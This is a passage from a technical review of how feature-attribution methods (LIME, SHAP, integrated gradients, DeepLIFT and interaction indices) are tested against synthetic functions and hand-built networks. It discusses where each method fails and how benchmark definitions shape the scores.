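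XAI-Bench calculates the correct attributions from the trained model. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, drew features from known distributions, such as a multivariate normal, and applied a chosen function to them to compute labels. They trained a model on these data and calculated Shapley values from the model's outputs, so the ground truth is correct even if the model is badly trained. Because they knew the feature distribution, they could average the model's output over the absent features given the known ones, which testers can only approximate with real data.

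In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on a curved additive function, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. The correlation with the correct Shapley values was 0.93 for SHAPR, 0.81 for SHAP, 0.71 for LIME and 0.53 for MAPLE. Part of SHAPR's lead comes from estimating the same version of the Shapley value as the ground truth. L2X scored −0.01, about the same as random weights, but they trained it on 1,000 cases, whereas its original tests used a million.

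With this design, the tester loses control over the structure of the model being explained. Of the four types of label function in XAI-Bench, only the piecewise linear one contains interactions. Its weights are 0, 1, 2 and so on when the features sum to a positive number, and are reversed otherwise. But a network trained on an additive function can also contain interactions, and the correct Shapley values then include their effects. To relate scores to interaction, a tester would have to measure the additive share of both the formula and the trained model.

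OpenXAI, a toolkit that Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, includes synthetic data made of normally distributed clusters. According to Lee and colleagues, there is a proof that a tester can compute the correct attributions for each cluster with the most accurate possible model. The proof does not cover the imperfect models that training produces.

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, instead measured how well their network had learned the function. Their test imitates predicting a region's climate from a map of sea surface temperatures. They generated a million maps of 458 grid points, with the same correlations as observed temperatures, and gave each point its own curve made of straight segments. The output is the sum of the curves' values. Each curve is zero at a temperature of zero, so with a baseline of zero,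 a point's correct attribution is the value of its curve at that point's temperature.

Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million maps, far more than real climate records provide, because they considered the comparison fair only if the network reproduced the function almost perfectly. On 100,000 maps held back from training, the network explained just over 99% of the variance, compared with 65% for a linear model.

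Even so, the best methods had an average correlation of only about 0.8 with the correct attributions. Two of them, occlusion and integrated gradients, would be exact on the formula. If Cᵢ is the curve of point i, setting that point to zero changes the output by

Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0) = Cᵢ(xᵢ)

Integrated gradients gives the same number, because the points do not interact. Both methods would have a correlation of 1 on the formula, apart from small numerical errors, so their lower correlations come from the network. Mamalakis and colleagues also expected less than perfect agreement for this reason.

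### Why a good fit is not enough

With independent features, a model that explains 99% of the variance could not be so far off. The difference between the fitted model f̂ and the true function f has a Hoeffding decomposition of its own, and its terms are orthogonal, so

E[(f̂ − f)²] = Σ E[(f̂_S − f_S)²]

where S runs over all groups of features, including the empty group for the constant. A small total error therefore means a small error in every main effect and interaction. The same holds for exact SHAP values. Each term's error is split equally among the |S| features in its group, so it adds only 1/|S| of its mean square to the total. The mean squared errors of all the SHAP values together cannot exceed the mean squared error of the model.

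A trained model can fit the function closely without learning a weak interaction. If the interaction accounts for 0.5% of the variance, a model with an R² of 99.5% may not have learned it at all.

The equation does not hold for correlated features, such as the temperatures of neighbouring stretches of sea. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ and the trained model is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. The two functions differ by 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which has a variance of 0.025. The true function has a variance of 3.9, so the model's R² is 99.4%. Yet at (1, 1) the features contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to the model, and 1 each to the true function. Mamalakis and colleagues mention that users can generate independent temperatures instead. Repeating their experiment with independent temperatures would show how much of the shortfall comes from correlation.

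If one feature is an exact copy of another, a model can even replace the interaction between them with curvature in one of them. Suppose the true function is x₁x₂ and x₂ always equals x₁. The model x₁² then fits every case exactly, including new cases from the same source, but it has no interaction because it doesn't use x₂. At (2, 2), with zero as the reference point, the Shapley values are 2 and 2 for the true function and 4 and 0 for the model.

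Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced a case of this kind in *AttributionLab* by training a network on two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the edge, and the other had round objects in both places. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when given only the edge objects, but with only the centre objects it did no better than guessing. The benchmark's ground truth would have included the centre objects, even though the network did not use them. This example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often it does.

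In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber and colleagues made the same objection to benchmarks for graph neural networks, since a network may not use the connections that the benchmark counts as correct.

Accuracy is a weaker check for classifiers than R² is for regression, because it depends only on which class scored highest. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the geoscience work to image classification, with a network that misclassified fewer than 1% of the test images. The paper treats this accuracy as the condition for a fair comparison. But two networks can agree on the class of every image and still differ in the scores that attribution methods explain.

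### Wiring a network by hand

Setting the weights by hand removes the training step, so the tester knows the network's function exactly. The network also has layers and gradients, so it can be used to test methods that cannot run on a formula.

Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One such neuron is enough for exclusive-or with inputs of 0 or 1:

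f = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes the product x₁x₂.

A similar neuron can multiply a switch c, which is 0 or 1, by a continuous feature x between 0 and some maximum M:

c·x = ReLU(x − M(1 − c))

When c is 1, the neuron receives x and outputs x. When c is 0, it receives x − M, which is never positive, so it outputs 0. The network w₁x + (w₂ − w₁)·ReLU(x − M(1 − c)) therefore gives x a weight of w₁ when c is 0 and w₂ when c is 1. Lee and colleagues test this kind of interaction.

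Zhang and colleagues built a larger network that finds the most common colour in an image, not counting the background. It starts with a component that checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For x = 6 and i = 5 this is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, and for x = 5 it is 0. Subtracting the check for "greater than 5" from the check for "greater than 4" leaves a component that outputs 1 only when x is exactly 5. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. Three such components recognise a chosen colour (R, G, B):

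C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 only if all three numbers match, so this is a three-way interaction. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and softmax turns the counts into probabilities.

The ground truth is +1 for pixels of the most common colour, −1 for pixels of the other foreground colours and 0 for the background. It applies to whole pixels, which avoids dividing the interaction among red, green and blue. The counts are sums, so different pixels interact only through softmax.

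To imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar data, the researchers also added channels that respond only to colours outside the design and connected them at random to the counting layers.

### Which methods failed

Zhang and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 by how well its attributions overlapped with the correct pixels, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, a dark grey that looks almost the same. Black is outside the network's design, so it activates the random channels. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, and it failed when the researchers scored positive and negative pixels separately. LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into regions. LIME failed at a pass mark of 0.5 with one algorithm, failed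 at 0.6 with another, and passed at both with a third.

The random channels also affected evaluations that do not use a ground truth. An insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of their attribution and records how quickly the correct class's probability rises. The correlation between the insertion test's ranking of methods and the ranking by ground truth was 0.42 without the random channels and 0.02 with them.

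Lee and colleagues built smaller networks by hand, each for one kind of behaviour, and trained an ordinary network on the same data for comparison. The table gives mean squared errors for four of their tests, with the hand-built network first and the trained network second.

| Method | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Logical "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
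| Integrated gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 | 0.000 / 0.033 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.352 / 0.180 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.063 |
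| Model's own prediction error | 0 / 0.160 | 0 / 0.032 | 0 / 1.100 | 0 / 0.002 |

In the cancellation test, a switch removes the contribution of a continuous feature. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests low risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Suppose the feature would add 4 to the output but the switch cancels it, leaving an output of 0. The benchmark adds the feature first and the switch second, which makes 4 and −4 the correct attributions. The gradient-based methods return 0 and 0, which Lee and colleagues explain by the zero gradients in the hidden layer.

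I doubt this counts as a failure. The interaction test adds the switch first and the continuous feature second. In that order, the correct attributions for the cancellation example would be 0 and 0, and the gradient-based methods would pass. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 2 and −2. Its squared error is then a quarter of the gradient-based methods' error, not far from the reported ratio of 0.055 to 0.175. Much of the error in this column may therefore come from the order used in the benchmark.

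The "meaningful zero" test is for features whose value of 0 affects the output, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues want a method to give such a feature a non-zero attribution. But they define the correct attribution as the change in output when the feature is set to 0, which is zero for a feature already at 0. A method therefore scores well on the test by giving the feature zero attribution, which is the error the test was meant to detect.

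Other failures do not depend on the definition. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, but on the hand-built "or" network KernelSHAP's error was 0.352 and Shapley sampling's was 0.010. The difference must come from how KernelSHAP estimates the values.

The clearest failure came in another test, where some features add the same amount to the score of every class. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so these features cannot affect the probabilities and should receive no attribution. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the Captum software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step. DeepLIFT's designers recommend the step for explaining the scores before softmax, but Captum applied it to the probabilities after softmax. Applying the step as recommended reduced the error to 0.000.

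### Whether hand-set weights are a fair test

The main objection to these tests is that trained networks do not resemble hand-built ones. Lee et al. and Zhang et al. both list this as a limitation, and the table supports it. On the "or" test, gradient times input had an error of 3.287 on the hand-built network and 0.066 on the trained one, although the two networks had almost the same outputs.

Exclusive-or shows how this can happen. On the network above, gradient times input gives −1 and −1 at (1, 1), as it does on the formula. A tester could instead wire the function as

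f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This has the same output for all four inputs. But at (1, 1) both neurons receive exactly 0, where common software sets the slope of ReLU to 0, so gradient times input assigns 0 to both inputs. The score therefore depends on how the tester wired the network, which they may have chosen for convenience.

Zhang and colleagues partly address the objection by making their networks look more ordinary. One has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half the parameter count of a small standard image network. They also built a version of the pixel counter in which some weights are random and the rest are set so that each pixel still adds exactly 1 to the count.

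Their main reply is that the test is meant to reject claims that a method is faithful for a whole class of models. They call a method faithful for a class only if it reaches the pass mark on every model in it, so a single failure is enough to reject the claim, however unusual the network. Passing proves nothing about other models. The reply works against methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which their designers present as suitable for any model. It is weaker against someone who recommends a gradient-based method only for trained networks, because a hand-built network may not belong to that class.

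The DeepLIFT fault is the best argument for hand-built networks. The same faulty software had an error of only 0.002 on the trained network, so a benchmark of trained models alone would probably not have revealed the fault.

As a compromise, Lee and colleagues also trained a model to follow a known rule. They fine-tuned two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever an unusual trigger word appeared in the prompt. Both versions responded correctly every time, but training had damaged one so badly that it solved only 8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 51% for the other. On the damaged version, removing one word at a time placed all the attribution on the trigger word, for a score of 1.00. The same method scored 0.08 on the other version, and none of the other four methods did better. The low scores could mean that the methods failed, or that the less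 damaged model also relied on the rest of the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell which, because training had set the model's weights and they had no formula to check the attributions against.

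## What happens to attributions as interaction and non-linearity increase

Attributions usually become less accurate as test functions become more complicated. The reason is harder to establish, because changing a function's interactions tends to change something else that affects their accuracy, such as the number of features, the strength of the signal or the quality of the trained model.

### Errors on generated functions

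In the largest early experiment, Carmichael and Scheirer ran five methods on the 2,000 random formulas from GENERATEMODEL. Every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors.

The averages are hard to compare because each method explained a different set of functions, from 39% of them for LIME to 91% for SHAP. SHAPR (40%) and MAPLE (80%) ran out of time or memory, so the functions they failed to explain were probably the larger ones. LIME's error appeared to fall as the number of features rose because it succeeded only on the simpler of the large functions. A fairer comparison would use only the functions that all five methods explained.

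LIME failed much more often than SHAP, probably because of how it alters inputs. Its standard software for tabular data draws new values from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the data. If a feature is uniform between −1 and 1, about 8% of these values fall outside that range, where a formula may be undefined. SHAP substitutes only values from the background data.

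Euclidean distance grows with the number of features partly because it adds up squared errors over all the groups of features being compared. If every group has the same error, going from 4 groups to 1,024 multiplies the distance by 16. Cosine distance does not grow in this way, so it is better evidence that the explanations themselves got worse.

The scoring also treats the constant part of each term differently for different methods. For example, cosh x₁, where cosh is one of the program's operators, stays between 1 and 1.54 when x₁ is between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 0.5 it equals 1.13, and the benchmark counts all of this as the contribution of x₁. A straight line fitted over the whole range is flat, so LIME gives x₁ a contribution of 0. SHAP gives −0.05, because it measures from the average of 1.18. But Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before scoring SHAP, which brings its value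 to exactly the benchmark's 1.13. They describe no such correction for LIME, MAPLE or partial dependence.

This may account for a result on the COMPAS data. Carmichael and Scheirer trained a spline model and a neural network that combined the same features in the same groups, yet LIME's cosine distance was 0.781 for the spline model and 0.062 for the network. The grouping can't explain this gap. They also mention that some of the estimated curves had the right shape but the wrong height, as one would expect if a method left out the constants.

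Carmichael and Scheirer also varied the number of non-linear operators per feature, from 0 to 1.5, but they do not list it among the properties that increased the error. This is weak evidence that non-linearity does not increase the error, because some of the operators are nearly linear. Between −1 and 1, a straight line explains 94% of the variance of exp(x) and 84% of the variance of x³, but none of the variance of x². The non-linearity setting also changes the operators inside the interactions.

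Only the functions without interactions isolate the effect of curvature. Carmichael and Scheirer published their formulas with the correct and estimated contributions, so other researchers could compare errors among the functions without interactions. They could also calculate each function's additive share, where it is defined, and check whether it predicts the error better than the number of interactions does.

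In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the study, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) blame the errors mainly on the assumptions that features are independent and that the model is linear near the case being explained. The first assumption cannot explain the errors on the generated functions, because their features were independent. The second applies to LIME and MAPLE but not to SHAP or partial dependence, so at least some of the methods must fail for other reasons.

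### How each method goes wrong

LIME's standard software for tables centres its altered inputs on the average of the data, not on the case it explains, and then gives more weight to those closer to the case. By default, the distance over which the weight falls is proportional to the square root of the number of features, d. If the features are standard normal, the weighted inputs are again normally distributed, and their centre for feature i is s·xᵢ, where

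s = 1 / (1 + 0.5625d)

When LIME uses many altered inputs, its linear fit to x₁² has a slope of 2s·x₁, so x₁ contributes 2s·x₁². Its linear fit to x₁x₂ has slopes of s·x₂ for x₁ and s·x₁ for x₂, so the two contributions add up to 2s·x₁x₂. LIME therefore recovers the same fraction, 2s, of a curved term and of an interaction.

This fraction is 94% with 2 features, 16% with 20 and 0.3% with 1,024. Dummy features count towards d, so adding them makes the explanation of the relevant features worse. LIME still recovers a linear term in full. A narrower neighbourhood increases s, but then few of the altered inputs carry much weight and the fit becomes noisy. As s approaches 1, LIME's contributions approach those of gradient times input.

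Gradient times input can also miss most or all of a feature's effect. The function tanh x rises from 0 to 0.995 as x goes from 0 to 3, but its slope at x = 3 is only 0.01, so gradient times input gives 0.03. The function (x − 1)² falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at x = 1 is exactly zero, so gradient times input gives 0 instead of −1. Both failures come from curvature in a single feature, and integrated gradients avoids them.

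A function can also level off in two features together. For example, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), where both slopes are zero. Removing one feature at a time also gives zero for each, as it did for the bird's beak and tail. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give ½ to each.

Methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling have a weakness that depends on interaction alone. If the function is additive and the baseline is fixed, adding a feature changes the output by the same amount in every order. A single order is then enough, however curved the function is. For a product of k features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zero, a feature adds 1 if it comes last and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley value is 1/k, and the average over M random orders has a relative standard error of

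√((k − 1) / M)

With 100 orders, the error is 10% of the correct value for a product of two features, 14% for three and 30% for ten.

KernelSHAP samples combinations of features instead of orders. For d features, the SHAP library's usual default is 2d + 2,048 combinations, which covers every combination for up to 11 features but only about 3% of them for 16. With 1,024 features, about 4,100 evaluations are used to estimate 1,024 values. The missing combinations matter only if features interact, so SHAP's errors should grow with both the number of features and the amount of interaction, and they did.

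The table gives the total share of a term's contribution that each method assigns when it explains the formula itself. The features are independent and standard normal, and each method uses its own reference point. The shares exclude sampling error.

| Method | Curved term, x₁² | Product, x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 200% | 200% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% |
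| Removing one feature at a time | 100% | 200% |
| Partial dependence | 100% | 0% |
| LIME, 2 features | 94% | 94% |
| LIME, 20 features | 16% | 16% |

Only removal and partial dependence respond differently to products than to squares. If the score of LIME or gradient times input falls as a tester adds products to a function, adding squares might have lowered it just as much.

### Comparing curved tasks with interacting ones

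Katakam's benchmark comes close to this comparison. Besides its linear and interaction tasks, it has a sparse task, in which the three class scores are sin x₀ + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄ and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃². Most of the variance in these scores comes from curvature if the features are standard normal, whereas the interaction task has no curvature.

For each task, Katakam generated 5,000 cases with each of four random seeds and trained a separate network on each dataset. The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct attributions. The structural shares follow from the formulas, and the last row is the highest correlation a method can realistically reach.

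| | Linear task | Sparse task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear share | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Curvature share | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Interaction share | 0% | 18% | 67% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| Realistic maximum | 0.76 | about 0.59 | about 0.65 |

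Every method has a lower correlation on the two non-linear tasks, but so does a nearly perfect explanation. In the linear task, all five relevant features affect the score of every class. Each score depends on only two or three features in the sparse task, and on three or four in the interaction task. If the correct attribution comes from the score of one class, more features tie at zero in these two tasks, which lowers the maximum possible correlation. The maxima in the table assume that the three classes are equally common.

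Gradient times input stays at about two thirds of the maximum on every task. Integrated gradients falls only slightly, from 73% to 67%. LIME drops from 91% on the linear task to 61% on the sparse task and 35% on the interaction task. With 20 features, the formula for s predicts a large loss on both non-linear tasks, but it does not explain why the interaction task is so much worse.

SHAP scores about 85% on the linear and sparse tasks but 72% on the interaction task. The drop may partly reflect how the benchmark defines correct attribution, since it credits each feature in a product with the whole product, while the Shapley value credits each with half. For x₀x₁ + x₂, the two definitions rank the features differently whenever the size of x₂ is between half the product and the whole product, even if SHAP computes the Shapley values without error.

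A benchmark of images contains an even sharper contrast between curvature and interaction. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated noisy grey images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. They trained classifiers on 40,000 images for each task and ran 16 attribution methods. They then measured how well the pixels with the highest attributions matched the pixels of the figures. There are four tasks:

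- In the linear task, images of one class have a T added near the top left, and images of the other have an L added near the bottom right.
- In the multiplicative task, the figures are in the same places but multiply the background instead of adding to it.
- In the translated task, each image has one smaller figure, moved and rotated at random.
- In the exclusive-or task, every image has both figures, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

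The best possible classifier for independent normal noise follows from the way the images are made. In the multiplicative task, the class changes the spread of the pixels inside the figures but not their average. The log-odds are therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of squared pixel values, which is additive. In the exclusive-or task, if t and l are suitably scaled sums of the pixels in the two figures, the log-odds are

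log cosh(t + l) − log cosh(t − l)

Reversing the sign of l reverses the sign of the log-odds. For any given value of a pixel in the T, both signs of l are equally likely, so the pixel has no main effect. By the same argument, pixels in the L have no main effect either.

With independent noise, the multiplicative task contains only curvature, and the exclusive-or task contains only interaction. The same pixels count as important in both tasks, and the convolutional network classified the images in both with an average accuracy of 100.0%. A trained network may not match the ideal classifier, but comparing these two tasks on that network comes closer to separating curvature from interaction than comparing either task with the linear one.

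Two of the 16 methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, generally did well on the linear and exclusive-or tasks with independent noise but struggled on various other non-linear tasks. These methods estimate which input pattern each neuron responds to by measuring how pixel values vary with the neuron's output. That probably works when a figure makes pixels lighter or darker, as in the exclusive-or task. In the multiplicative task, the average pixel value is the same for both classes, so the methods have little to detect. Pure interaction may have been easier for them than pure curvature.

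LIME did badly on all four tasks, including the linear one, where neither interaction nor non-linearity can explain its failure. Clark and colleagues ran it with the Captum library's default settings, which use a few dozen altered images, too few for a linear fit to determine 4,096 separate coefficients. LIME did better on a smaller version of the benchmark with 8-by-8-pixel images.

The tasks also differ in how visible the figures are, because Clark and colleagues chose the signal strength for each task so that the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy. On smooth backgrounds, the figure's weight in the image was 0.02 in the linear task, 0.1 in the exclusive-or task and 0.375 in the translated task. In the last two, a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier outperformed nearly all the attribution methods. Clark and colleagues explain the methods' difficulty with smooth backgrounds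 by suppressor variables, which are pixels that help the classifier cancel noise but are unrelated to the class. But a smooth background has few edges, so a filter easily finds a clearly visible figure. The filter may therefore have done better because the signal was stronger in these two tasks, rather than because non-linearity affected the attribution methods.

The number of important pixels also changes. Before blurring, the two large figures in the exclusive-or task cover 512 pixels, while the single small figure in the translated task covers 64. If an explanation were random, 12.5% of its top pixels would be correct in the exclusive-or task but only 1.6% in the translated task, so the raw scores are not comparable.

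None of these studies varies interaction while holding curvature fixed, or the reverse. Future studies could do both with the three-term function from the section on building test functions, raising τ and lowering λ to increase interaction, or raising γ and lowering λ to increase curvature.

### When the model fails first

An attribution method cannot find features that the model has not learned to use. *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters by hiding a few relevant features among an increasing number of random ones in datasets of only 1,000 cases.

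Two of the datasets each have two relevant features, both uniform between 0 and 1. In the exclusive-or data, the class depends on whether the two features are on the same side of ½. In the ring data, a case is positive if its distance from the centre of the unit square is between about 0.235 and 0.465. Neither class has a linear component. Interaction accounts for all the variance of the exclusive-or class and about 70% of the variance of the ring class. The other 30% comes from curvature, because a feature close to 0 or 1 puts a case outside the ring whatever the other feature's value.

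Passemiers and colleagues increased the number of features from 2 to 2,048. For each method, they ranked the features by the average size of their attributions over many cases and counted how many of the top two were relevant. The table gives the average over all the numbers of features tested. A random ranking would score 18%, mostly because any ranking scores 100% when there are only two features.

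| Method | Model | Ring | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | neural network | 26.5% | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | neural network | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Shapley sampling | neural network | 23.5% | 52.3% |
| Built-in importance | random forest | 100% | 54.5% |
| TreeSHAP | random forest | 100% | 40.2% |

For the neural network, attributions scored higher on the exclusive-or data than on the ring data, the opposite of what we would expect if interaction were the main difficulty. The network's predictions on the ring data were close to chance once there were more than 32 features, so it had learned little correct structure for the methods to explain. The scores depended far more on what the network had learned than on the attribution method used. All ten methods that Passemiers and colleagues applied to the network scored within about three percentage points of each other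 on each dataset, while the gap between the datasets was more than 25 points.

The random forest had the opposite problem. A decision tree chooses its splits one feature at a time, according to how well each split separates the classes. Splitting on either ring feature separates the classes a little, because each has a main effect that accounts for about 15% of the variance. Splitting on one exclusive-or feature does not separate them at all, so the algorithm is no more likely to choose it than a random feature. Passemiers and colleagues note that three well-chosen splits would classify the exclusive-or data perfectly, so the forest can represent the function but has difficulty finding those splits.

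TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, found fewer of the exclusive-or features in the random forest than the forest's built-in importance score did. Both methods were applied to the same forest, so training cannot explain the gap.

Another dataset combined the ring and the exclusive-or with a third rule, a noisy sum of two other features. The networks tended to find the exclusive-or features, the tree-based models found the ring features, and most models found the features in the sum. Passemiers and colleagues conclude that when additive and interacting features occur together, only the additive ones can be detected unless there are many cases per feature. A tester who increases the interaction in a function without adding training data may therefore be measuring how much the model fails to learn.

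Overfitting causes a different error. Katakam's networks classified 100% of their training cases correctly, despite random noise in the labels, but only about 85% of new cases in the two non-linear tasks. Katakam attributes the gap to label noise that no model could predict. However, a network that reproduces noisy training labels perfectly has also learned the noise, and it may use irrelevant features to do so.

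On the interaction task, the five methods gave between 40% and 63% of their attribution to features with a correct attribution of zero, compared with 7% to 30% on the linear task. Some of this credit may accurately describe the network, and some may belong to features that affect only the scores of competing classes, if the benchmark counts those as irrelevant. But gradient times input, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values give zero to dummy features when they explain the formula itself, so any credit they give to a feature that appears in none of the three formulas must come from the network.

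## Testing methods that report interactions

Much of the dispute over correct attributions is about how to divide an interaction among single features. Some methods avoid this division by giving separate scores to pairs or larger groups of features. A tester can compare these scores directly with the interaction terms in the test function's formula, as long as both follow the same definition of interaction.

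### Scores for pairs and groups

Most of these methods extend the Shapley value. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, present a software library that implements many of them. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others come from background data. For two features i and j, and a set T of other features already present, the following difference measures how far the joint effect of i and j departs from the sum of their separate effects:

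Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The pairwise Shapley interaction averages this difference over every possible T. With n features it is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) / [(n − 1) · C(n − 2, |T|)]

where C(n − 2, |T|) is the number of sets of the same size as T. Every size therefore has the same total weight.

In the earlier example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + 5x₃ at (1, 3, 1), the difference for x₁ and x₂ is 6 whether or not x₃ is present, so their interaction is 6. The other two pairs score zero. Adding this 6 to the Shapley values of 4, 6 and 5 would give 21 instead of 15, because those values already include the interaction. The k-SII index corrects for this by subtracting half of the pair's score from each member, which leaves 1, 3 and 5 for the single features and 6 for the pair.

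Two other indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give the same scores here. The three indices differ only when the function contains interactions of a higher order than the explanation allows. Take x₁x₂x₃x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, and an explanation limited to single features and pairs:

| Index | Each of the 4 features | Each of the 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
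| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

k-SII keeps the Shapley interaction as the score of each pair and adjusts the single-feature scores until the total is right. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature the effect it has when no other feature is present, and moves everything else into the pairs. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that best reproduce v(S) over all combinations of features, by weighted least squares. A benchmark that took one index as its ground truth would mark the other two wrong even if software computed them exactly. If the explanation may include groups of four, all three indices give 1 to the whole group and 0 to everything else.

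### Ten functions for a neural network detector

Testers can avoid choosing an index by asking only which pairs of features interact. An early standard for this was the suite of ten functions in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017). The functions combine products, exponentials, roots and other terms of up to ten features, and some of their interactions overlap. In all but one, the features are distributed uniformly between −1 and 1.

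The researchers built the suite to test their own method, neural interaction detection. It trains a network on 10,000 cases and then uses the first layer's weights to score each pair of features. For each neuron in that layer, it takes the smaller of the absolute weights connecting the two features to the neuron and multiplies it by an estimate of the neuron's influence on the output. The pair's score is the sum of these products over all the neurons.

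Tsang and colleagues measured how often an interacting pair scored higher than a non-interacting one. Their method averaged 0.92, and Additive Groves, which compares tree models with and without a given interaction, averaged 0.87. The H-statistic averaged 0.76, two-way analysis of variance 0.72 and a lasso regression with product terms 0.70.

Some of the H-statistic's errors probably occur because it defines interaction differently from the suite. The suite counts every pair within x₈x₉x₁₀ as interacting. But x₁₀ averages zero, so the average output for fixed x₈ and x₉ is flat, and the H-statistic detects no interaction. It scored 0.797, and it would score about 0.8 if it ranked these three pairs at random and all the other interacting pairs of that function perfectly.

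The suite also showed that scores depend on the network. Tsang and colleagues added a small separate network for each feature so that the main network would not have to model main effects. This raised the score on one function from 0.85 to 0.996, because the plain network had modeled main effects with neurons that mixed several features.

On another function, the same change lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.70. That function includes √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which the network approximated with a separate parabola for each feature. This approximation loses little accuracy because main effects account for about 97% of the term's variance. The detector found little or no interaction among the three features. That result may correctly describe the fitted model, but the benchmark counted it as an error.

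### The same scenarios on true functions and fitted models

Oh separates errors of the method from errors of the model by running every test twice. The first run explains the true function itself. The second explains a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network, each trained on 3,000 slightly noisy cases from that function. There are eight features, uniform between 0 and 1, and eight scenarios:

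| Scenario | Function |
|---|---|
| Additive | a weighted sum of x₁ to x₄ |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ and x₃, with a product of x₁ and x₂ that counteracts x₁ |
| Two pairs | x₅, with a product of x₁ and x₂ and a product of x₃ and x₄ |
| Exclusive-or | exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, plus 0.5x₃ |
| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ |
| Correlated | the pair function, with x₁ and x₃ correlated |

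The suppressor scenario is named after the counteracting product and does not involve suppressor variables. Interaction's share of the variance, calculated from the formulas, is 13% in the pair scenario, 27% in the three-way scenario, 32% in the conditional scenario and about 92% in the exclusive-or scenario.

Oh compared k-SII with TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes interaction values for tree models exactly, and with a new method, localized CBFI. CBFI compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect when the other features also have their actual values, and counts the difference as interaction. It scores a pair by calculating the difference Δᵢⱼ only when all other features are present.

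The table gives mean precision over the seven scenarios that contain interactions. Precision is the share of the k highest-scoring pairs that truly interact, where k is the number of interacting pairs. The label "Averaged" means that the pair scores were averaged over many predictions before ranking.

| Method | Ranking | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
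| k-SII | each prediction | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | each prediction | | 0.906 | 0.912 | |
| Localized CBFI | each prediction | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| k-SII | averaged | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
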